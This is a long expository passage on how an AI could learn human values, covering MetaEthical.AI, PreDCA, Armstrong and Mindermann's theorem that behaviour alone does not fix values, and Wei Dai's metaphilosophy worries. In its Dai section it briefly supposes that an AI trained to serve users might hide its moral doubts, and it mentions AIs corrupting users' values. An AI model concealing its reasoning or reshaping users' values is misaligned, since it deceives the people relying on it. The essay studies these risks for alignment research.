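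In the first stage, the AI looks for the brain's decision algorithm, which describes the brain in terms of degrees of belief and preferences instead of neurons. It needs a translation from brain states to states of the algorithm. Letting the brain run and then translating the result must give the same answer as translating first and then running the algorithm.

More than one algorithm may pass. *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* lists Ku's additional criteria for choosing between them. The best algorithm greatly compresses the brain's workings and explains as much of them as possible. It also has coherent probabilities and pursues its goals rationally, including its higher-order goals about what to value and how to decide. Philosophers call this kind of interpretation "charity" because it assumes people mostly make sense.

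Access to the woman's brain could settle the painkiller case even if nobody gave her new information. If she fears addiction, something in her brain should represent that risk and push her towards refusing. If she just dislikes relief, her brain should work differently, and an algorithm that assigns harm a probability of 0.34 should describe it badly.

The second stage gives the algorithm's symbols their content and works out what the person would ideally value. The simplest symbols refer to sensations, and more complicated ones build on them through logic and causation, as in "whatever causes this sensation". The AI then simulates all the ways the person might continue and combines the values they end up with. A continuation counts for more if it is likely, if it satisfies the person's own higher-order standards, and if unrelated influences have not distorted her values. Suppose the woman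 thinks she should not base decisions on unfounded fears. A future in which she reads the evidence and loses her fear would count for much more than one in which she becomes addicted and comes to love the tablets. Finally, the AI expresses everyone's values in terms of events in the world and combines them with a social welfare function, a rule for turning many people's values into one ranking.

Ku regards this as cleaner than Christiano's definition, which simulates a whole person with all her biases. The difference is smaller than it sounds, because MetaEthical.AI also simulates people and relies on the weights to remove the distortions. Ku turned to simulation after trying to extract people's standards and apply them directly, and deciding the brain was too messy for that.

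One reader asked how the AI would recognise a distortion, since one person's bias may be another person's taste. Ku answered that a distortion is any change in someone's values that does not come from satisfying that person's own higher-order standards. The AI can apply this definition without having any taste of its own, but only if the first stage has found the right standards. Another reader noticed that the social welfare function only ranked outcomes, so it could not choose between a middling outcome and an even chance of the best or the worst. Ku agreed to make it rank gambles as well.

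Ku knows of only one part of the theory that no computer could calculate, Kolmogorov complexity, and would replace it with an approximation. The rest should be computable in principle, though the amount of computation may be what Ku calls "super-duper exponentially exponential". About 42% of the procedures had automated tests, mostly the easier ones. Ku has therefore shown that a theory of interpretation can be precise enough to program, but nobody can yet check whether it gives sensible answers about a real brain.

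### Finding the person as well as her values

Ku's AI is told from the start which parts of the world are human brains. In Vanessa Kosoy's protocol, PreDCA ("precursor detection, classification and assistance"), the AI must also find the humans. Soto (2022) explains the protocol in fairly plain language in *Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA, distilled*.

PreDCA builds on a theory that Kosoy and Alexander Appel set out in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*. Infra-Bayesianism extends Bayesian reasoning to agents too small to describe the whole world they live in, using sets of probability distributions instead of a single one. In the physicalist version, each hypothesis covers both the physical world and the outputs of programs. To find out whether the universe is running a program, the AI checks whether the world would look different if the program had a different output. For example, if a robot would move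 left when the program outputs 0 and right when it outputs 1, the universe is running the program. On this view, a person is also a program that the universe runs.

The AI then has to tell which programs have goals. Kosoy and Appel measure the goal-directed intelligence of a program *G* by how hard it is to match by luck:

g = −log₂ Pr[L(π) ≤ L(G*)]

L is the expected loss, so lower is better. *G\** is the policy that the program follows, and π is a policy drawn at random from some baseline. If one random policy in 1,024 does at least as well as *G\**, then *g* is 10.

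Almost any behaviour perfectly pursues the goal "do exactly this", so PreDCA penalises complicated goals. It gives each candidate utility function *U* a weight proportional to 2^(g − K), where *g* is the program's score for that goal and *K* is the goal's Kolmogorov complexity. In Soto's example, Alice takes an apple, a pomegranate, a strawberry and a tomato from a basket. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the basket holds sixteen kinds of produce, with plenty of each, that four kinds are red, and that a random policy picks each kind with equal probability. Four random picks are all red one time in 256, so "pick red things" has a *g* of 8. They match Alice's exact list one time in 65,536, so the list has a *g* of 16. But if "pick red things" takes 5 bits to describe and the list takes 20, the scores after the penalty are 3 and −4, and the simple goal is 128 times as probable.

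A longer record can reverse this result. Each further red item adds 2 bits to the score for "pick red things" but 4 bits to the score for "do whatever Alice's brain would do". The description of her brain gets no longer, so with enough picks the useless goal would score higher. Kosoy and Appel suggest a baseline that favours simple policies. This should help, because the chance of drawing a copy of Alice's policy would then not keep shrinking as she picks more items.

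With these tools, the AI looks for its precursors, meaning any agents that could have prevented it from existing. These include the person who switched it on, perhaps her cat (which could have chewed through the cable), and even distant aliens who could have invaded Earth. To pick out the user among them, the AI uses a rough scientific model of humans and checks whose actions affect it most directly. It then infers her utility function from what she did before the AI existed, so it gains nothing by manipulating her afterwards.

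PreDCA gives the AI no special access to brains, only its own observations and the model of the world it builds from them. The definitions set no practical limit on computing power, so the AI would have to estimate quantities it could not calculate. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) offers a different measure of goal-directedness, based on a method from reward inference, and algorithms for computing it. Its experiments are small, but they suggest that measuring goals may be feasible in practice.

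Soto hopes that the preference for simple goals will separate people's values from their biases, reasoning that biases make a goal more complicated. The painkiller case casts doubt on this. "She dislikes relief" is a very simple goal, and refusing tablets serves it well. If she wants relief and the real risk of harm is 1%, refusing is a poor policy and gets a low score. PreDCA would seem to favour the wrong answer unless it also took her mistaken belief into account, and Armstrong and Mindermann argue that simplicity cannot solve this kind of problem in general. Soto does say that the most important condition for PreDCA to work is that the theory give common-sense answers in messy real situations.

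Kosoy considers another problem the strongest objection to the underlying theory. The mathematics requires that, other things being equal, an agent never prefer the universe to run fewer computations. An agent that cares only about its own experiences must then rank death as the worst possible outcome, and no agent can rank any world below nothing at all. Many people disagree, including some in severe pain. Kosoy and Appel suggest that humans may not be the kind of agent their theory describes, or that something is wrong with the theory. They also consider the possibility that people who seem to prefer death to some kinds of life do not quite believe that death is the end.

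They argue that an AI with this flaw would still do nearly what its user wants in most plausible situations, because it would rarely have to choose between the destruction of everything and something worse. Kosoy later called PreDCA the most promising direction she knew of for solving alignment, then developed another proposal, PSI. One reviewer of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, her research programme, guessed that some version of PSI could become a provably aligned AI, given enough time and the right assumptions about human psychology.

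## Why behaviour alone does not determine values

With a noisy-rational model, an AI can use a woman's refusals to infer what she wants, because the model fixes in advance how people turn wants into choices. Real people depart from the model in systematic ways, so the AI would ideally learn her values and her way of choosing together. Armstrong and Mindermann (NeurIPS 2018) proved that behaviour alone cannot separate the two, and argued that preferring simple explanations does not help.

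In this example, the AI's task is as easy as possible. It knows the woman's whole policy, including what she would do in situations that never arise, and how the world responds to her actions. It would learn nothing from watching her for longer, because it can already predict everything she does.

Researchers already knew of two milder problems with inferring rewards. Doubling every reward leaves the best behaviour unchanged, but this is harmless because the ranking of outcomes stays the same. An AI that has watched someone in only one environment may be unable to tell several reward functions apart. Watching her in other environments can fix that, but it may not help if she might be irrational.

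### Every reward function fits every policy

A planner *p* produces a policy *p*(*R*) from a reward function *R*, and we call (*p*, *R*) a planner-reward pair. The pair is compatible with the woman's behaviour when *p*(*R*) = π, where π is her actual policy.

The first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function *R*, some planner *p* gives p(R) = π. To prove it, let *p* be the planner that ignores its input and always returns π.

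Suppose the woman takes the tablet when her pain is severe and refuses it when the pain is mild. Some planner turns a love of relief into this policy, and another turns a hatred of relief into it. A third gets there from a passion for stamps. These planners are absurd, but the AI has no grounds for dismissing them unless somebody supplies some. In Bayesian terms, the likelihood of her policy given a reward function is

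P(π | R) = Σ_p P(π | R, p) · P(p)

and it has no value until somebody specifies P(p), the prior over planners. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as an instance of Hume's gap between *is* and *ought*.

The second result limits how well a cautious AI can do if it gives up on identifying the reward function and looks for a policy that does tolerably well under all the candidates. The regret of a policy under a reward function is the value it loses compared with the best policy for that function. Let *M* be the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward function. Whatever policy the AI follows, its regret is at least *M*/2 under some reward function that her behaviour cannot rule out.

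This is because every reward function has a negative. Take the reward function and policy that produce the regret *M*. Under that reward function, the best and worst policies differ in value by *M*, and the AI's policy lies somewhere between them. If it is in the lower half of that range, its regret is at least *M*/2. If it is in the upper half, its regret is at least *M*/2 under the negated reward function, which reverses the order of the policies.

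For example, suppose the AI must either relieve the woman's pain or leave it alone, and one of these is worth +1 and the other −1. The wrong choice has a regret of 2. If the AI tosses a coin, its expected value is 0 and its expected regret is 1, whichever action is better. No other rule has a lower worst-case expected regret.

This bound describes the worst case, so the AI would not necessarily do this badly by the woman's real values. It comes from earlier work by Everitt and colleagues on AIs that observe a corrupted reward. One referee of Armstrong and Mindermann's draft saw little new in it and advised them to emphasise the result about simplicity.

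### Explanations that are simple and wrong

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simple hypotheses does not solve this problem, although it usually makes theorems like these matter less. Occam's razor should rule out a planner that turns a passion for stamps into a rule about tablets, since it looks needlessly complicated. But they give three "degenerate" explanations that fit any policy perfectly and are hardly more complicated than the policy itself.

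In the indifferent explanation, the reward function is zero everywhere and the planner returns π regardless of the reward. The woman wants nothing and just follows her rule about tablets.

The greedy explanation uses a planner that picks the action with the highest immediate reward. Its reward function, R_π, gives 1 to whatever she does in each situation and 0 to anything else, so all she wants is to do what she does. In a talk on the result, Armstrong described this kind of explanation as "humans are fully rational", because it treats every decision we make as the best we could have made.

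The anti-greedy explanation reverses both the planner and the reward function. Its planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward, and its reward function is −R_π. Under this explanation, the woman hates everything she does.

| Explanation | Reward for refusing in mild pain | Reward for accepting in mild pain | How she chooses | What an AI serving this reward would do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
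| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Follows a fixed rule | Nothing in particular |
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | Takes the highest reward | Make sure she keeps refusing |
| Anti-greedy | −1 | 0 | Takes the lowest reward | Get her to accept |

A fourth explanation is more worrying because it is as detailed as the true one. Suppose that the neighbours are right, and that the woman wants relief but exaggerates the risk of addiction. Call this explanation (p, R). Now define −p as the planner that reverses the sign of every reward before passing the rewards to *p*. Then

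(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

In this version, she wants pain and addiction but consistently pursues the opposite, and she has the same exaggerated idea of the risk. An AI that believed this version would try to make her suffer.

To see why a preference for short programs does not exclude these explanations, take the shortest program that outputs any compatible pair. A short extra routine can apply the planner to the reward function, which gives the policy π. Another can turn π into any of the three degenerate pairs. These routines stay the same length however complicated the person is. If they never need more than *c* bits, then

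K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(simplest compatible pair) + c

where *K* is Kolmogorov complexity. With invented numbers, if the simplest compatible pair takes a million bits and *c* is 200, each degenerate pair takes at most 1,000,200. The sign-reversed pair is also within *c* bits of the original, because reversing the signs again restores it.

The argument needs a programming language in which *c* is small. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language "*c*-reasonable" if the conversions add at most *c* bits, and "reasonable" if *c* seems intuitively low enough. Most standard languages should be reasonable, since a short loop can find the action with the highest reward. But someone could design a language in which the neighbours' explanation is the single character "0" and every other explanation is very long. Nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable in general, though it would be odd to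 make an AI's safety depend on a language designed around the right answer.

Other measures of simplicity have similar trouble. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that the indifferent pair remains among the simplest when the measure also counts running time. The other two pairs do too, provided that planners can read a reward function's source code. Limiting the complexity of the reward function alone does not help, because the indifferent pair has the simplest possible reward function and the greedy pair has a very simple planner. Rohin Shah, introducing Armstrong's earlier version of the argument, found the proof suggestive but noted that it is specific to Kolmogorov complexity and does not clearly extend to every machine learning technique for favouring simple models.

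### The part that remains a conjecture

An explanation can be close to the simplest and still be far less probable than the simplest one. A simplicity prior usually halves an explanation's weight for each extra bit, so an explanation 200 bits longer than its rival starts out 2^200 times less probable. If the neighbours' explanation were the simplest, it could still be much more probable than the degenerate ones.

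Armstrong and Mindermann therefore need a further claim, that any explanation people would find reasonable is much more complex than the simplest one. If a reasonable explanation took 10,000 extra bits in the example above, the degenerate explanations would be at least 2^9,800 times more probable. They call the claim a conjecture and argue for it informally, because nobody has a formal definition of a reasonable explanation. Such a definition would probably solve the original problem.

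Their first argument is that describing human bias takes a lot of detail. In an experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. A full explanation has to specify how strong this effect is for each person and product, including why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. A degenerate explanation needs none of this detail, because it treats either every choice as perfect or every choice as a mistake.

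They also argue that much of this detail goes beyond the policy. In a 1984 study by Joan Miller, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. People disagree about which choices are rational in the Allais paradox, a puzzle about gambles, and some change their minds after hearing an argument. Even the order of questions can affect how people describe their own values. An explanation of the woman's behaviour would therefore depend partly on who was explaining it. Finally, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to infer values from behaviour, without success.

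One critic accepted the proofs but thought these arguments missed the point. Human behaviour is complicated, and if brains really do produce it by pursuing goals in a biased way, the shortest program for the woman's policy might already contain her true planner and reward function. The degenerate explanations would then be slightly longer, because they would have to add something to that program. The critic also thought the argument proved too much, because it would equally undermine the use of simplicity in physics, which most people trust. Physicists explain events by laws and initial conditions, but they could construct a degenerate explanation in which the "laws" are just a list of everything that happens.

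Armstrong replied with an analogy to compressed files. Suppose one file unpacks into a picture of the woman's policy, and another unpacks into the same picture plus a detailed map of her mistakes. The second file must be longer unless there is a simple way to work out the map from the picture, and nobody has found one. He also denied that physics is similar. A physicist with unlimited data and reasoning power could predict everything and would have nothing left to work out. But someone who could predict everything the woman does would still have to decide which of her choices were mistakes.

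The critic answered that this assumed what was in dispute, and that seems right. The failure to find a simple route from policy to biases is some evidence for the conjecture, but not strong, since nobody has a short program for a human policy to examine. The critic also suspected that Occam's razor was insufficient, though for a different reason. A mature theory of the brain may describe many interacting parts, with no clear division between a planner and a reward function. People would then have to argue about which parts an AI should serve and which it should improve on.

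The sign-reversed explanation is a problem even without the conjecture. An AI that averaged over only (p, R) and its reverse would pursue R as long as R were even slightly more probable than −R. But simplicity favours the true explanation only if it is the shorter of the two. Their lengths may differ by only a few bits, and which one is shorter can depend on the programming language.

### How people manage to read each other

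The theorem applies to brains as well as computers, yet the woman's neighbours tend to agree about what she wants, and she may well confirm that they are right. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions about goals and rationality, which they did not learn from observation. Children presumably learn some of these assumptions from their parents, but a child who learns from a parent's remarks about what other people want is already assuming that the remarks are accurate.

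Armstrong later suggested that this might work because evolution gave people one mental module that estimates what others want and another that uses those estimates to predict behaviour. The modules differ little from person to person, so two neighbours reach similar conclusions about the woman, as does she when she applies her own modules to herself. Because the two modules evolved together, guessing her goals also helps the neighbours predict her behaviour, which makes the goals seem like plain facts about her.

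The commenter Veedrac objected that this treats people as arbitrary mathematical functions, when they are physical beings with real likes and dislikes. Veedrac compared this to temperature, which is not subjective even though people can choose whether a scale's numbers go up or down as things get hotter. In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong replied that having a preference is an interpretation people choose to make, not a fact about the world. He argued that a superintelligent AI could study every video feed, predict people perfectly and still conclude that they are fully rational, and that "It would not be wrong."

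That goes further than the theorem. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that a policy does not identify a reward function, which leaves open whether other facts do. Heat flows from hotter objects to colder ones, so its direction shows which of two objects is hotter, whatever the temperature scale. Veedrac thought a person's emotional states could play a similar role. An observer who fully understood those states might have a good reason to reject the reversed explanation, but that understanding would require more than a record of what the woman does.

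### Whether speech or brain structure would settle it

The obvious extra evidence is what the woman says. If she says she should have taken the tablet, it seems unreasonable to conclude that she wants nothing. One reader of the paper thought such statements would rule out the degenerate explanations.

But her remarks are also behaviour, so a complete policy already includes them. The indifferent planner produces "I should have taken it" just as it produces the refusal. Armstrong answered that an AI has to decide whether a remark is true before using it as evidence about her values. Assuming that people's statements of regret are usually accurate would help the AI a lot, but that is a normative assumption.

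Looking inside the brain can provide information that behaviour does not. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who is playing poker against Bob. Bob can beat her hand only with four tens, but he has been playing with great confidence. Alice calls his bet. She may want money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, think from his confidence that he holds the four tens, and want to flatter him by letting him win. The two reward functions are exact opposites, and the call fits both. If Alice were a computer program, her code could show whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether she called because she expected to win or to lose.

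This works only if the parts of the code mean what their names suggest, and neurons have no names. Armstrong gives an even simpler example of an agent whose entire algorithm is to keep pressing one button until an outsider flips a switch, then press a second button until the outsider flips it back. The agent might want to press the first button, in which case the switch is like coercive brain surgery. It might want to press the second, in which case the switch frees it from a constraint. Or the switch might change what it wants. Similarly, if hypnosis made the woman start accepting tablets, people could argue about whether it had cured a fear or overridden her values.

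Steven Byrnes asked whether a perfect model of the human brain would help, and Armstrong responded with a post that distinguishes between knowing what an agent does, knowing the algorithm that produces its behaviour, and knowing which parts of that algorithm are beliefs, preferences and so on. Simplicity helps a lot in inferring the algorithm from behaviour. It helps much less in labelling the algorithm's parts, because the simplest labelling may classify nearly the whole brain as an "action selector" and leave almost nothing for preferences, much like the indifferent explanation.

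Further assumptions can exclude such labellings, for example that preferences change more slowly than beliefs, or that a red face and shouting indicate anger. Armstrong thinks a few such assumptions might let an AI work out the rest of human psychology. He also considers the possibility that beliefs, biases and preferences are too entangled to separate, even with a large set of examples.

A different objection was that the same proof would show that computers have no files. Someone could describe a computer perfectly in terms of physics without mentioning files, and could divide its states into "files" in endless absurd ways. Files are still a useful approximate description, and so are values. The objector thought one could define values meaningfully, if imperfectly, by adding a rough premise, such as that people's actions serve their values better than most alternatives would.

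The reply was that the analogy offered some insight but should not be relied on too heavily. Armstrong's more general answer to such objections is that the two sides may disagree about very little. He says that nobody can deduce values without some premise, and the objector responds that the premise is obviously true. Even if it is, someone would still have to give it to an AI. Files are also an easier case than values because people designed them, and anyone can check a proposed definition by opening a folder.

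### Supplying the missing assumptions

A more practical disagreement is over how much the programmers would have to add. One commenter on Armstrong's version of the result described picking up a knife in the kitchen and making a sandwich instead of stabbing himself. He argued that this was enough to rule out a reward function that favoured the stabbing, and countless others. Armstrong agreed that each such example rules out some explanations, but he expected many others to remain that were simpler than the right one. He thought that by the time the programmers had excluded all of them, they would have written the right explanation by hand. The commenter still thought that a modest number of tests might leave mostly harmless candidates. The theorem does not settle the disagreement, because it shows that learners need some assumptions but not how many.

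Armstrong and Mindermann were hopeful that a few assumptions would be enough, and mention an attempt that starts from a noisy-rational planner and adapts it to fit a systematically irrational agent. Armstrong looked for further assumptions in how people ordinarily distinguish biases from values. In *Normative assumptions*, he considers three versions of the anchoring experiment. In the first, people offer more for a product after hearing a high but irrelevant number. In the second, they offer more because the seller complimented them instead of insulting them. In the third, they know the exchange will be broadcast to the world. He calls the first response a bias and the third perfectly rational, with the second somewhere in between.

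The offer could change in the same way each time, so the difference comes from what people think ought to matter. Armstrong suggests that people treat strong emotions, and the stories they tell about themselves, as sources of real preferences, and dismiss isolated quirks. He would first train an AI to recognise these emotions and stories, then let it interpret what people say about their values. He admits that this is vague and that different cultures would fill in the details differently.

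His 2019 research agenda is the most detailed version of this approach. The Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) describes the agenda as a kind of reward inference in which people build in the assumptions and the AI does most of the inferring. It starts from "partial preferences", a person's mental comparisons between two situations that differ in one respect. The woman may imagine this evening with less pain and prefer it, then imagine being dependent on tablets and dislike that.

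The AI works out what her thoughts refer to by checking which features of the world they reliably track. It also asks short hypothetical questions, because long ones might create preferences she did not have before. It then extends the partial preferences to new situations, weights each by how strongly she holds it, and adds them together into a single utility function. Her preferences about her own preferences adjust the weights, so if she wishes she were less afraid of tablets, the fear counts for less. *Full toy model for preference learning* works through the procedure for a simple agent with contradictory and incomplete preferences.

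The theorem does not apply to the agenda, because the agenda uses mental models, which are part of how the brain works and not just of its behaviour. Armstrong says explicitly that treating the comparisons a person makes in these models as her preferences is a normative assumption. He gave the approach at least a 10% chance of offering a route to safe AI.

Armstrong expected it to be hard to give an AI an understanding of other minds, since people use that understanding without being able to spell it out. A commenter pointed out that people can't spell out how they recognise cats either, yet machines learned to do it from examples. Armstrong accepted that similar methods might work here if the AI trained on the right data. This makes the theorem seem less of an obstacle, because people can supply normative assumptions without being able to state them. A programmer who labels headlines as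 clickbait is judging that readers will click on them but do not really want to read them, and a system that learns from the labels picks up that judgement.

Training from human feedback still requires such assumptions. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) point out that any method for learning a person's hidden reward function from feedback assumes some model of how she forms preferences, even if only implicitly. They study whether people can learn to express their preferences in a way that better fits the model, rather than changing the model to fit people.

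Armstrong still worries that labelled examples reflect judgements people make in familiar situations, while an AI may create unfamiliar ones. His later work concerns this problem. AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022) describes concept extrapolation as extending a concept sensibly when circumstances change, as physicists did with "mass" after special relativity. An AI that had learned "relief" from evenings with painkillers would have to extend that concept if it invented a drug that left the woman's pain intact but stopped her from minding it.

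## Whether an agent must be able to do philosophy to learn values

Suppose the household AI invents a drug that stops the woman from minding her pain. She may not know whether this would give her the relief she wants, because she has never had to choose between losing the pain and losing her dislike of it. She could decide by thinking it over, perhaps with friends who raise cases she has missed. Until then, her behaviour may not contain an answer for the AI to find.

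Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, thinks that many important questions about values are unsettled. People use philosophical reasoning to settle them, but nobody can yet say what makes such reasoning good. If he is right, a formally specified agent could have perfect data about people and still lack their method for deciding what they value.

### Philosophy as a slow method for unfamiliar questions

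In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, Dai compares people with machine learning systems, which extrapolate more or less at random when an input is unlike anything in their training data. People, however, sometimes notice that a case is unfamiliar, feel confused and stop to think, as when they ask whether insects matter morally. Dai suggests that philosophy may be a fully general but painfully slow way of solving problems.

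Philosophy also has no clear stopping point. A mathematician can end an argument by producing a proof, but perhaps no number of objections and replies is sure to end a philosophical one. Dai compares philosophy to a type of computer, described by Jürgen Schmidhuber, that can change what it has already printed. The computer solves a problem if it eventually stops making changes and its final answer is correct, but an onlooker can never tell whether the current answer is the final one.

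People have sometimes got around this slowness by using philosophy to find a faster method. For example, they worked out how to do science and no longer had to philosophise about each question in physics. Dai wants to do the same for philosophy itself, by understanding philosophical reasoning as well as people understand mathematical reasoning. He calls this "solving metaphilosophy". In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023), he admits that he was making little progress alone and that almost nobody else seemed interested.

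### Specifying philosophy, copying it or leaving it to people

*The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019) lists several options for programmers. They could try to answer all the important philosophical questions before they build the AI, specify philosophical reasoning explicitly, have the AI copy it from humans without anyone understanding it, or keep humans doing it. Dai thinks it fairly likely that the first option would take people at least a hundred years.

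An explicit specification would suit a formally specified agent best, since programmers could write it into the agent like any other mathematics. AI Impacts' *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom* attempts something like this. It defines wisdom as a set of high-level rules of thumb for predicting what will happen if an agent uses its rules for planning and inference.

A specification could be wrong without anyone noticing. In *Please, Don't Roll Your Own Metaethics* (2025), Dai recalls that when he was an intern in a cryptography department, his boss asked him to break a random number generator that someone elsewhere in the company had invented for a product. The inventor had rejected the standard advice to use algorithms that had already survived extensive attempts to break them. Dai thinks people should be as reluctant to build an AI around their own theory of value as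 they should be to use their own cryptography. Unlike cryptographers, who know what a successful attack looks like, philosophers often disagree about whether an objection has succeeded.

An AI that copied how humans do philosophy would not need a theory of how philosophy works. Dai divides what the AI would have to copy into proposing new arguments, judging existing ones, and updating a hidden mental state that changes how a person does both. A machine might learn from examples to judge arguments and then search for the ones it rates highest. But there are few examples of people having new philosophical ideas, and nobody can observe the hidden state. An AI that had learned only to judge arguments might agree with people for years and then reach conclusions they never would.

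One commenter proposed building many models of philosophical reasoning, comparing them with one another and with careful human reasoning, and acting only on answers that were acceptable under most of the models. Dai thought this much riskier than understanding how philosophical reasoning works, because every model might fail on some undiscovered class of problems.

Training could also distort the copy. In *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence* (2025), Dai argues that anyone who reasons well about ethics today should be unsure what values are. An AI that reasoned well would therefore give some probability to moral realism, and so to the possibility that it should do what is objectively right even when its users want something else. Training it to serve its users would tend to suppress this doubt. The AI might become convinced that there are no moral truths, or it might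 hide its doubts.

This argument assumes that the AI's philosophical beliefs can change its motives, so it applies less to an agent with a fixed mathematical goal. A reply to Dai suggested having one system research philosophy without acting on its conclusions, while others act for people. That could remove the conflict, but the developers would still need a way to tell the research system when its philosophy was good.

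If humans keep doing the philosophy, they could stop technological progress after building AI and reflect for thousands or millions of years. Alternatively, AIs could remain corrigible (accept correction from their users) and protect the users while the users reflect. Dai's main worry here is that people's values are easy to corrupt. Someone could use AI to change them deliberately, or an AI could change them by accident, perhaps by asking a question. Competition would push AI companies to give users what they ask for, including things that might corrupt their values. If the companies kept control instead, the power might corrupt the people who ran them.

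In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, Dai suggests that defending people against AI persuasion may require solving metaphilosophy, which could take decades. Such a defence has to distinguish good arguments from merely persuasive ones. In another comment, Dai says that the solution may also have to convince everyone.

### Leaving metaethics to the user

On a more optimistic view, an AI that does what its users intend can leave metaethics to them. Suppose a user tells it to "maximise ethical goodness". If asked, she would say that goodness might include things she had not thought of, and that its meaning would not change if power corrupted her. Her intention covers both points, so the AI would keep looking for what she had missed and would not follow her if she became corrupt. The remaining dangers are that she is selfish, or that something has warped her judgement before she gives the command.

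This view still defines value indirectly, because the user's intention is roughly what she would say if someone asked her straight away. Her immediate answer is much easier to predict than the result of a million years of reflection. The view also leaves most of the philosophy for later.

A commenter on *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* asked why people and a corrigible AI could not solve metaphilosophy together, since this should be easier than solving it without the AI. Dai replied that the AI might be much worse at philosophy than at technology, because the obvious ways to train it in philosophy seem risky and companies have more reason to pay for technical ability. The commenter thought that AI might instead narrow the gap, because humans are only just capable of philosophy and there may be more room for improvement, but called these intuitions fragile and probably wrong. Dai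 was still discussing the issue in 2026, in Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy?*, an interview about whether AI's wisdom must lag behind its skill in coding, mathematics and science.

Dai's more serious objection concerns who the user is. In a draft he posted as a comment on *Reminder*, a post about how morality is unsolved, he says alignment researchers tend to imagine a user like themselves. Such a person knows she is unsure of her values and wants to think carefully about them, so an AI can help by keeping her safe and giving her time. Other people have no interest in careful philosophical inquiry, and their values can change in extreme ways through ordinary contact with others. If an AI gives them enormous power, they may use it to reshape the world around whatever they believe at the time. The AI could instead reflect on their behalf, but it would then need the method that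 nobody can specify.

The argument for leaving metaethics to the user depends on her agreeing that goodness might include things she has missed. A fanatic might deny this. Leaving metaethics to a thoughtful user therefore seems reasonable, but the argument doesn't show that an AI can serve everyone without doing any philosophy.

### A value learner with the skills of a scientist

Roger Dearnaley thinks a value learner needs only the skills of a good scientist. In *Requirements for a STEM-capable AGI Value Learner (my Case for Less Doom)*, he argues that any AI able to do scientific research must be able to consider several conflicting hypotheses, estimate the probability of each, and find cheap, safe experiments to decide between them. A value learner can treat claims about what people want in the same way. It has to start from educated guesses about the probabilities, because no real computer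 could use a prior that covers every possible program.

Those guesses may be wrong, so Dearnaley wants the AI to work with a range of them and to assume the worse ones when it assesses a risky plan. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the new drug is worth +10 to the woman if she only wants to stop suffering, and −20 if she also wants to keep her normal reaction to pain. If the AI gives the second hypothesis a probability of 10%, the drug has an expected value of 7. At 50%, the expected value is −5. An AI whose guesses range from 10% to 50% will use the −5 and not give her the drug.

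The AI can then ask her. Suppose she says she would welcome the drug, and that this answer is nine times as likely if she only wants to stop suffering. The probability range for the second hypothesis narrows to between about 1% and 10%. Even on the worst guess, the drug is now worth 7, so the AI can offer it.

Scientists also have to know where their models stop working. In theory, quantum physics could predict all of chemistry, but the calculations are usually too hard, so chemists use approximate models that hold only under certain conditions. Dearnaley argues that an AI that kept track of such limits would be just as careful with its model of human preferences. It would not fill the world with Soares's happy-looking dolls, because it would realise that its evidence about people's preferences did not extend to such a world. It would want to learn more about people before changing much,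 and Dearnaley thinks surveying them about the new possibilities might even become the main limit on the pace of change.

An AI that confidently relied on crude models in every field would be a poor scientist. This is a good reply to the fear that a value learner would confidently pursue a crude model of what people want, but an AI could avoid that mistake in physics and still make it about people. Dearnaley accepts that an AI might become good at the hard sciences first, and expects that a value learner would see this as an urgent problem and fix it. When he wrote the post, he knew of no way to get all the necessary skills from a neural network alone.

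June Ku also aims to replace philosophical judgement with something a machine can calculate. Ku thinks programmers can formalize conceptual analysis, the philosopher's work of saying what a concept such as "relief" or "good" applies to. Ku's program could then, in principle, work out from the woman's brain whether the drug would give her what she wants. Dai's warning applies here because this is an explicit specification of part of philosophy. If Ku's theory is wrong, the program could apply it perfectly and still give the wrong answer.

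### Whether anything counts as evidence

Dai and Dearnaley disagree most fundamentally about whether anything counts as evidence for a philosophical conclusion. Suppose the woman refuses the drug, but the AI predicts that she would be glad of it after taking it. One hypothesis is that her values are what she judges them to be now, and another is that they are what she would judge them to be after taking the drug. Both predict that she will refuse now and that she would be glad if she took it, so neither observation changes their relative probability, and more experiments of the same kind would not help.

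Dearnaley's cautious AI could withhold the drug while both hypotheses remained open. This is an advantage, because the AI could avoid a disaster without solving the problem. Caution gives less guidance if the woman is in agony and withholding the drug might also be a terrible mistake. It also fails if the programmers have excluded one of the hypotheses, for example by defining good outcomes as those that people will be happy about.

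Dearnaley, who is not a moral realist, would base ethics for AI on evolutionary psychology and sociology, and hopes that science will take over questions from philosophy. These sciences can explain why people dread pain and which rules a human society could live by. Someone still has to decide that such explanations should determine what an AI does, and it is hard to see what experiment would support that decision.

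The philosopher Timothy Williamson holds that philosophy is a science. *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (2026) describes his view that philosophy advances through small contributions from thousands of researchers, and differs from other sciences no more than they differ from one another. If so, an AI that could do the other sciences could probably do philosophy too. The post nevertheless concludes that Dai is more likely to be right. One reply pointed out that people have at least a rough formalization of science in Solomonoff induction, which predicts by giving more weight to simpler programs, and of mathematics in logic and set theory, but have nothing similar for philosophy.

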